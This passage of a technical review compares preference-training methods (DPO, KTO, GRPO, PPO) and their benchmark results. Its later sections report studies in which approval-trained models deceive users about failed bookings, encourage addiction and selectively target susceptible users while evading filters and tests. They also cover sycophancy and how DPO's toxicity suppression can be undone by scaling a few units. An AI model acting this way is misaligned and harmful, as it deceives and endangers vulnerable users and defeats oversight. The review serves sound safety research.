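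These results support the training recipe much more strongly than the psychological explanation for it. A program that checks mathematical answers has no perception of probability to imitate, though Liu and colleagues suggest that human biases may still matter because the reasoning is in human language. In the chat tests, the judge was another language model. Random rejection, the version closer to the theory, did no better than simple clipping, and widening or narrowing the clipping range changed DPO's win rate by only about two points. All of this is consistent with clipping just preventing overly large updates.

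Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. Without that change, the results were as bad as those from ordinary offline training, while updating the reference model without clipping nearly matched online training. A simpler explanation is that a reference model one step behind keeps all the log-ratios close to zero. DPO therefore gives every pair about half of its maximum weight throughout training, even pairs the policy has already learned, much as GRPO weights the pairs in a group equally.

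In the same study's comparison of online and offline training, the online runs reset the reference model with every new batch, while the offline runs kept the original one. Some of the online runs' 1.3 to 1.6 times advantage may therefore come from the moving reference model rather than the fresh samples.

### Which difference deserves the credit

A moving reference model can't explain the whole gap, because Tang and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference in both online and offline training, and online training still did better. Their experiment with shuffled data is the best evidence that sampling from the current model helps, since it changed only the order of the data and kept the same responses, labels and loss.

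The reward model matters mainly because it can score samples from the current model. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model offline and online. Offline DPO, which used scores for only the starting model's responses, gained 7 points on AlpacaEval, while scoring the current model's responses gained 31. The form of the feedback may matter too. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's numerical scores agreed with people more often than its choices between two responses did. They used the scores to weight ordinary supervised fine-tuning on fresh samples, and this outperformed both Guo and colleagues' method and online RLHF.

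Most of RLHF's advantage over offline DPO therefore appears to come from fresh samples scored by a judge that is reliable on them, and little of it from the choice between DPO's loss and GRPO's. A developer who can't sample continuously can recover much of the benefit by generating new responses every few dozen steps, or by updating the reference model while training on old responses that the policy could have generated.

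## How the methods compare in controlled tests and released models

Researchers who propose a new loss tend to tune it more carefully than its rivals. To remove that advantage, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested eight direct alignment methods with the same starting models and data. They also used a similar search for settings, with at least six values of beta and usually several learning rates for each. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days. The researchers conclude that after tuning, the other seven methods performed about as well as DPO or worse.

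### Eight losses in one framework

The eight losses differ in how they score a response and how they use the scores. Most score a response by its log-ratio, as DPO does. ORPO and a related method, ASFT, instead use the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the response's typical probability per token. For example, $p = 0.8$ gives odds of 4.

Pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) separately raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's. Cal-DPO is a borderline case because its loss also contains a term like DPO's.

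ORPO and ASFT originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage, with no beta parameter. Gorbatovski and colleagues split them into two stages, using Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback. This raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, similar to DPO's 23.4%. ASFT's rose from 14.5% to 16.4%. In a separate experiment, they added a beta to both losses and tuned it, which raised the win rate on the same benchmark by another 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On summaries of Reddit posts, tuning beta raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, far more than the differences papers usually report between losses.

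The table gives the main results for the tuned methods. The summaries column shows the win rate against reference summaries, judged by GPT-4o, and the Arena-Hard column also shows a win rate. The mathematics columns show the average percentage of correct answers over six benchmarks.

| Method | Form | Summaries, Llama 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
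| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

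Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard and on mathematics with the larger model, and the same happened on Mistral 7B. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so this result would arise by chance one time in 70, which is the paper's p-value of 0.014. The choice between log-ratios and odds made no consistent difference. The pairwise form did not help on summaries, where nearly every method won over 90% of comparisons.

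The effect is modest. At 14 billion parameters, the pairwise methods averaged 1.5 points more on mathematics than the pointwise ones, but both groups gained about seven or eight points over SFT. The best beta also varied a lot. For DPO it was 0.003 on Llama 8B, far below the usual 0.1, and 0.05 on Qwen 14B, so a comparison that uses the default beta can understate DPO's performance.

### Why the pairwise form might help

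Gorbatovski and colleagues think the explanation lies in scores that are high or low for a whole prompt. Suppose the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. With beta at 1, the pairwise loss is

$$-\log\sigma(3-1) = 0.127.$$

Lowering both scores by 2 leaves this unchanged. A simple pointwise loss like ASFT's is

$$-\log\sigma(3) - \log\sigma(-1) = 1.36,$$

and lowering both scores by 2 cuts it to 0.63, although the ranking is the same as before. A pointwise method therefore spends part of the network's capacity on removing a bias that doesn't affect which response wins.

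On an easy task, the network has spare capacity, and on a very hard one, it can learn little of either the bias or the difficult comparisons. The difference should therefore appear at intermediate difficulty, which fits the results. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found support for this explanation in a toy experiment, where they added an artificial bias to half the prompts and trained networks of one to eight hidden units. The explanation remains a hypothesis for full-sized models, and they limit it to fixed datasets of preference pairs.

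### What this implies for KTO

KTO is a pointwise method, but Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't test it. Their results still bear on it, because one of the methods they did test is nearly the same. If KTO's reference point is fixed at zero, its weights are 1 and each pair supplies one good and one bad example, the two losses add up to

$$\big[1-\sigma(\beta r_w)\big] + \big[1-\sigma(-\beta r_l)\big] = 1 - \sigma(\beta r_w) + \sigma(\beta r_l),$$

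where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. APO-Zero's loss is the same expression without the constant 1, so training is identical. APO-Zero was the best method on summaries and the best pointwise method on Arena-Hard, where its score of 17.3 was within the margin of error of DPO's 19.0. It trailed DPO by about two points on mathematics at both sizes.

Full KTO has a moving reference point, but it uses the same one for a whole batch, so it can't remove a bias specific to a single prompt. KTO therefore probably has a small disadvantage on clean pairs. This is little evidence of how it performs on the unpaired data it was designed for.

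### Does KTO's advantage on mathematics recur?

In the KTO paper, KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K after training on UltraFeedback, and a version of KTO with its reference point fixed at zero scored 9.5 points higher than DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested APO-Zero, which is equivalent to that version, on the same benchmark. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, APO-Zero scored 80.7% and DPO scored 83.0%. With the larger model, they scored 87.2% and 87.3%.

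The results probably differ because DPO trained better in one study than in the other. DPO barely improved on SFT in the KTO paper, but Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned DPO runs beat SFT by about 16 points at both sizes. They also trained on pairs of mathematical solutions, whereas the KTO paper used UltraFeedback, a general dataset, so the two studies don't contradict each other outright. KTO may still work better when the preference data have little to do with the test.

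Weak DPO baselines are common in work on mathematical reasoning. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), which proposes scoring each step of a solution, ordinary DPO lowered GSM8K accuracy on three of four models, by 7.0, 16.2 and 61.0 points, and raised it by 0.9 on the fourth. Almost any method that trained normally would compare well with the run that lost 61.0 points.

*Step-KTO* (2025) compares plain KTO with several pairwise methods on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After one round of training, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 56.2% of the problems with KTO, 55.8% with SimPO, 52.6% with IPO, and 58.2% with IRPO, which adds an SFT term to DPO. With 500 problems, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so KTO was roughly level with the others. The paper's own method, which marks individual steps as well as final answers, reached 59.4%. Li's comparison of 20 losses,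 including KTO, likewise found none that significantly beat DPO on GSM8K.

KTO's large lead on mathematics therefore hasn't recurred. Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Humanline*, which two of KTO's authors helped write, offline DPO did slightly better than offline KTO on AlpacaEval 2. In *Bathys*, search agents trained with KTO did better than those trained with DPO at both sizes, although Chen and colleagues don't treat KTO's small gain over SFT at the larger size as statistically significant.

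KTO might have an advantage when the good and bad responses are almost identical. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) reports that DPO failed on calls to software tools in which the wrong version often differed from the right one by a single parameter value. The tokens before the first difference have the same context in both responses, so their gradients cancel in DPO's loss. This explanation doesn't clearly favour KTO, though, because KTO gives both examples the same weight at the start of training, so the gradients of their shared tokens also cancel if both examples are in the same batch.

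### Data matter more than the algorithm

In an earlier study from 2024, Ivison and colleagues ran the largest comparison of DPO with PPO on general tasks. They changed the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts in turn, and averaged the results over six kinds of ability, from coding to safety. The data had the largest effect. They ran DPO on 14 datasets, starting from Tülu 2 13B, which scored 56.8 after SFT. The averages after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

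The worst results came from votes on Chatbot Arena, mostly because training on the 2024 votes reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best came from a version of UltraFeedback that averages separate ratings for different qualities of each response. Using the dataset's single overall rating instead gave 60.3. Larger datasets were not reliably better, since 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer did as well as 158,530 human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness.

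The next table shows the results of adding the other changes one at a time, always with UltraFeedback as the preference data. The right-hand column shows results for the same recipe on Llama 3 8B.

| Training | Tülu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.8 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 61.0 | 64.1 |
| PPO, reward model the same size as the policy | 62.2 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 65.8 |
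| ... and more mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 | 58.9 |

Preference training with DPO added 4.2 points on the first model, replacing DPO with PPO added 1.2, and the larger reward model added 0.6. The paper's text states that DPO beat PPO on Llama 3, but PPO has the higher score in its results. The extra prompts lowered Llama 3's reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

Ivison and colleagues also compared PPO with DPO on five datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both. PPO scored higher on all five, by a small but statistically significant average of 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 points higher on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were also far more likely to work through a problem step by step, which may explain the better reasoning. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety is misleading, because it comes almost entirely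 from the Chatbot Arena votes, where PPO scored 12.1 points higher. On three of the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO.

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on preferences in one domain and tested them in another. In one test, models trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts summarised news articles. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against reference summaries of the news articles, as judged by GPT-5-nano.

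| Training data | SFT only | DPO | KTO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit for both stages | 36.1 | 38.3 | 51.1 | 58.8 |
| SFT on Reddit and news, preferences from Reddit | 57.3 | 68.5 | 55.4 | 60.7 |
| SFT on news, preferences from Reddit | 54.9 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 63.1 |
| Synthetic news data for both stages | 83.4 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 80.2 |

KTO was 13 points ahead of DPO in the first row and 13 behind in the second. In another task, models learned preferences about engineering answers and then answered questions about cooking. Which method led again depended on the SFT data, so a test with only one of these set-ups could have favoured either method.

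GRPO did best when the developers had only Reddit data, which is some evidence that online training transfers better to a new domain. But the synthetic data made more difference than any algorithm. A larger model wrote a summary of each news article, and the researchers labelled it as preferred to the original summary. With these data, SFT alone did at least as well as any of the preference methods, but models trained this way gave much the same response each time they answered a prompt.

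### DPO as a middle stage

Many open developers now use DPO before reinforcement learning. *Tülu 3* (2024) set out a sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Allen Institute for AI used this sequence again in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). For its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, it searched over DPO learning rates, selected the best DPO versions, and trained them further with reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions with checkable constraints.

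The institute's next report, *Olmo 3*, measures what each stage contributes by training its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without DPO, and with and without a version of GRPO. It averages scores over ten benchmarks, including AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
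|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO added 2.6 points to the average, slightly more than reinforcement learning did on its own, and using both gave the highest average. DPO improved programming most but made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions, which reinforcement learning greatly improved. These scores come from one run each, so the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning may not be real. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when given up to 32 attempts at each, which suggests it had learned to solve new problems, not just to produce its existing solutions more reliably.

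To build the preference data, the team took two responses to each of 200,000 prompts, using one from Qwen3 32B as the preferred response and one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected response. Nobody judged the individual pairs, because the team assumed that the larger model's responses would usually be better. More SFT on the preferred responses lowered an earlier version's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The model therefore gained from the contrast between the two responses.

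DPO mattered more for the version of Olmo that answers without long reasoning. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, DPO raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 74.4% to 86.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.4%. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 35.2% and then to 67.8%. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than DPO did on these harder problems, whose answers a program can check.

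Llama 3 Instruct's training included a preference stage, but according to *Olmo 3*, most recent open efforts to build reasoning models had left this stage out. The report names SmolLM3, a small open model from 2025, as an exception. Many developers had seen preference training as a way to match human tastes and thought it less useful for solving harder problems. The Olmo results suggest that they may have missed an inexpensive improvement.

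### KTO in a released model

KTO is rarer in this role. The Bathys search agents, released in November 2026, were trained with SFT, then KTO, then reinforcement learning. For KTO, the developers marked a search as good if it was complete and its evidence supported the answer. Bad searches included those that gave wrong answers and those that continued after finding enough evidence. The developers weighted good and bad examples equally and set beta to 0.1.

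The reinforcement learning stage used a modified form of group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a method related to GRPO that compares the old and new policies' probabilities over a whole response instead of token by token. The modification accounts for an agent's need to compress its notes during a long search. The table shows the results when Chen and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model with ordinary GSPO instead. All four benchmarks test web search, and BrowseComp-ZH and Xbench are in Chinese.

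| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Seal-0 | Xbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then KTO | 66.5 | 75.8 | 49.6 | 62.0 |
| ... then ordinary GSPO | 66.0 | 65.7 | 43.2 | 52.0 |
| ... then modified GSPO | 75.5 | 72.0 | 62.2 | 70.0 |

Ordinary GSPO lowered all four scores, three of them by at least six points. The modified version raised three but lowered the BrowseComp-ZH score by nearly four points. Training on fresh samples therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement over a good offline model. On a task this long, the details of the reinforcement learning algorithm mattered more than the choice between KTO and DPO.

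### What adoption can and can't show

Most of this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. *Tülu 3* calls post-training data and recipes both the most important and the least transparent part of model development, and says open recipes lag behind proprietary ones. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have said they train on preferences, but outsiders can't repeat their comparisons or see how much each stage contributes. So the popularity of DPO among open developers is weak evidence about what works best in the strongest models.

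Developers also choose DPO because it needs less computing power. In the reinforcement learning stage for Olmo's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, 20 groups of GPUs generated responses while eight trained the policy, and the training GPUs were idle 75% of the time, waiting for new responses. The 7-billion-parameter model's run took about 15 days before the team cut it to six with better software. DPO avoids this wait, so a team can try many datasets and learning rates, as the Olmo team did, and then use reinforcement learning only on the best resulting model.

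## Do the trained models behave well? Toxicity, flattery and manipulation

Win rates and benchmark scores measure whether a judge likes a model's responses or a program accepts its answers. A model can do well on both and still flatter its users, lie to them or encourage them to harm themselves, because people sometimes reward such behaviour. Preference training doesn't reliably prevent it. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) found that training on general-purpose preferences often made models worse on tests of toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy.

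### Training on users' approval

KTO makes it easy to train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that users leave. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where this can lead. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already had safety training, and trained it on the approval of simulated users in four kinds of conversation:

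- In therapy conversations, a user with a problem such as gambling or drug use wants approval for giving in to it.
- In booking conversations, the user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who try it have a good experience, which raises their later ratings.
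- In political conversations, the user asks a question that reveals their own views.

Another language model played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the current model held new conversations, and the researchers marked the highest-rated one-sixteenth as good and the lowest-rated one-sixteenth as bad. In most runs, that meant ten of each from every 160 conversations. They then made one KTO pass through these examples, with beta at 0.1, and started the next round with the updated model. Unlike most of the KTO experiments described so far, this one used fresh samples from the model being trained.

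Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it behaved harmfully in all four settings. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work to sell was a clever plan, and explained how to avoid being noticed. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. When users asked for advice, it left out the risks, so more of them took the harmful step. It also agreed with even the most extreme political views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed the same problems.

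Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool consistently fails, and harmful choices lead to pleasant outcomes. The results show that such behaviour can emerge from ratings alone, but not how often it would emerge with real users.

### Finding the susceptible users

Most people in therapy would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users rated harmful encouragement highly, and the chatbot received notes describing them as gullible or dependent on it. The other users gave sensible ratings, and the notes described them as independent.

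When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently is the best way to earn high ratings from both. It also makes the problem hard to find, because someone checking a random sample of conversations would see almost nothing wrong.

The model also learned to target susceptible users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In another experiment, half the users were susceptible and the only clue was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the susceptible users faster than it had with the original notes. When the two groups' opening messages were identical, the model had to work out from the conversation which users were susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and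 20% of conversations with the others.

KTO's resistance to wrong labels gives little protection here. It helps when a few wrong labels conflict with many correct ones on similar responses, but these labels don't conflict. Susceptible users consistently reward one kind of response, other users reward another, and the model can tell the two groups apart. The loss doesn't distinguish this pattern from legitimate personalisation.

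### Safeguards and tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. The first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when these data made up 75% of the total, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried adding the rejected conversations to the bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best, and it sometimes made the harmful behaviour subtler. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all. The filter missed much of this, even though it was instructed to count hiding an error from the user as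 deception. In therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

Standard tests barely detected the change. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Even when every training user was susceptible, scores often stayed about the same. When only 2% were susceptible, scores were no different from the original model's. Mixing in safety data improved the scores, so a developer relying on these tests would have concluded that the safeguard worked, but the model was still harmful in therapy conversations.

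The tests missed the problem because their prompts didn't resemble the conversations in which the model had learned to misbehave. A language model that judged responses to the training prompts could detect open encouragement of addiction but often missed subtler steering. Usually only the developer can run this check, because outsiders don't have the training prompts.

Williams and colleagues also asked one trained model to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, even though the training hadn't involved any written reasoning. In one case it reasoned that a man needed methamphetamine to keep his job. This is weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But it suggests that developers can't rely on the reasoning to expose the problem.

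### Is KTO to blame?

The approval ratings seem to matter more than KTO's loss. Williams and colleagues started with a version of expert iteration, which applies ordinary SFT to the conversations with the highest ratings. It led to similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably, so they switched to KTO. They expect stronger reinforcement learning methods to make the manipulation more effective. But they didn't train with PPO or DPO, so we can't tell from their results whether KTO does more or less harm than those methods with the same ratings.

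Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared PPO with DPO. Their chatbot advised simulated shoppers who wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see which products had the feature. A larger language model played the shopper and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers used the same preferences to train PPO's reward model and to form DPO's training pairs. They scored the shopper's real benefit as −1 for buying a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a product with it, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

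The researchers collected preferences in two ways. In one, the shopper judged the conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, the shopper first learned the simulated outcome of the purchase, which didn't depend on what the chatbot had claimed. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction, immediate feedback | Real benefit, immediate feedback | Satisfaction, feedback after outcome | Real benefit, feedback after outcome |
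|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, both methods produced a chatbot that shoppers liked but that misled them. The lowest possible score is −1, so PPO's average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of its shoppers bought something without the feature they needed. For DPO, the figure is at least 51%. PPO's real benefit was significantly lower than DPO's. This would make sense if PPO is better at raising the reward model's score, since a higher score helps users only when it reflects what benefits them. However, the experiment covers a narrow task and doesn't show which part of PPO caused the difference.

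Changing when the shopper gave feedback affected the real benefit far more than changing the algorithm did. It raised the benefit by 0.69 for DPO and 0.89 for PPO, and the two methods ended with the same benefit.

Liang and colleagues confirmed the effect with 200 human participants and two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO. Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. Once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, they rated the first 2.65 and the second 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

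### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, had a similar problem in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

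OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a small change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer's lead is

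$$0.2(1-w) - 0.6w = 0.2 - 0.8w.$$

Training favours the frank answer as long as the thumbs signal has less than a quarter of the weight. Above that, it favours the flattering answer, even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, as the benchmarks had in the experiments with simulated users. The automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. OpenAI wrote in an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, a remedy similar to the one that worked for the simulated shoppers.

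The episode shows that separate reward signals and reinforcement learning don't prevent sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

### Flattery from data that contain none

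Developers can also make a model sycophantic without user ratings. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 factual questions that all the models could answer correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

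The cause was the choice of models that wrote the training responses. About half of the DPO pairs set a preferred response from Qwen3 32B against one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When one model $C$ writes every preferred response and another model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)},$$

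where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the two models' probabilities for the response. Training therefore rewards whatever $C$ does more than $R$, including habits that nobody wanted to teach. Across 15 DPO runs with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Training only on the Qwen pairs produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels on those pairs cut it to 0.6%.

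The responses looked harmless. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the preferred response wasn't sycophantic. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help, because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset. Choosing the responses from a wider pool of models did help. For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 had selected from a pool of 23 models, and training on those pairs alone caused less than half of the increase.

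Blank and colleagues repeated the training with six losses other than DPO's, including KTO and SimPO, and all of them made the model at least as sycophantic. SFT on the preferred responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Most of the effect therefore depends on the contrast with the rejected responses, which is also what made DPO useful in Olmo's training.

They didn't test RLHF on these pairs. But a conventional reward model would be trained on them with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so its ideal reward is also the log-ratio of the two models. A model trained with RLHF would probably pick up some of the same habit, unless the reward model generalised differently to conversations in which users push back.

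### How DPO reduces toxic output

When developers deliberately train a model against a bad behaviour, the ability may remain in the network. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined this in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each of its layers contains a block of 4,096 units. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the text at that point, the block adds

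$$\sum_i g(h\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

to it. Each unit has a key $k_i$, which determines when the unit is active, and a value $v_i$, which makes certain words more likely. The function $g$ is close to zero when the key doesn't match the text. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal numbers, then looked for the units whose values pointed in the same direction. Many of these units promoted swearing and insults.

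They then ran DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one harmless and one toxic. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic units had hardly changed, but many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted $h$ so that it matched the toxic keys less closely.

Suppose $h\cdot k_i$ was 2 for some toxic unit before training and 0.2 afterwards. The unit is then almost inactive, but multiplying its key by ten would bring the product back to 2. Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven units by ten, and toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its level before training. The model's ability to predict ordinary text stayed the same.

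*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later tested this explanation by setting only the toxic units to their activity levels after DPO. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of the full reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of DPO's effect must come from elsewhere in the network. The two findings are compatible, because a few strong units can be enough to bring toxicity back even if many others helped to reduce it.

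Changing keys requires access to the weights, but there are other ways to undo safety training. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples was enough. In the simulated-user experiments, a few rounds of KTO overcame Llama 3's safety training even when more safety data was added. None of these experiments compares DPO with PPO, so they don't show that DPO's safety training is easier to undo than PPO's. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains why DPO's changes to the model were so small and widespread. If so, RLHF may have the same weakness, because it uses the same penalty.

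### Comparisons on the same data

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on the same preferences and measured changes in the opinions the models expressed. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT changed these opinions the most. Llama 3 3B's answers on immigration became much more neutral after SFT on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, and more supportive after SFT on the synthetic Alpaca dataset.

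The effect of preference training depended on the data as well as the algorithm. The table shows how much the average probability of a supportive answer changed. The last row is for Llama 3 3B trained on synthetic pairs in which the preferred response always took the supportive side.

| Preference data and topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
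| UltraFeedback, immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| UltraFeedback, climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Synthetic pairs, immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |

A rise of 0.20 or 0.27 on climate change is too large to call minimal, which is how Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes with UltraFeedback. Their conclusion that PPO preserves the values learned in SFT fits only the synthetic data, because on UltraFeedback PPO increased support more than DPO did on two of the three topics. PPO also changed the model's values more on the synthetic data when the researchers lowered beta, so some of the difference between the methods comes from their settings.

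Reinforcement learning can also raise or lower sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 40 GRPO runs, 20 that emphasised a value, such as mentorship, and 20 that suppressed one. On a scale from 0 (strongly challenging the user) to 6 (explicit validation), a neutral run scored 2.61. Nineteen of the runs that emphasised a value scored higher than the neutral run, and all 20 that suppressed one scored lower. Most of the individual differences were within the margin of error, but the overall pattern is clear.

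Direct comparisons on harmlessness are scarcer. In Xu and colleagues' safety test, most of PPO's lead over DPO came from the data. Training with DPO on pairs of near-identical responses can even make a model refuse less often. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested both KTO and DPO, and its safety scores varied much more between languages than between training methods.

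No published experiment seems to have trained models with DPO, KTO and RLHF on the same human judgements and compared the models' honesty or harmlessness. Blank and colleagues tested DPO and KTO but not reinforcement learning on the preferences. Liang and colleagues and Bhatia and colleagues tested DPO and PPO but not KTO, and both relied on language models for their preference labels or their main measurements. An experiment comparing all three methods would also need to record who gave each judgement, since people disagree about which responses are harmful or flattering.
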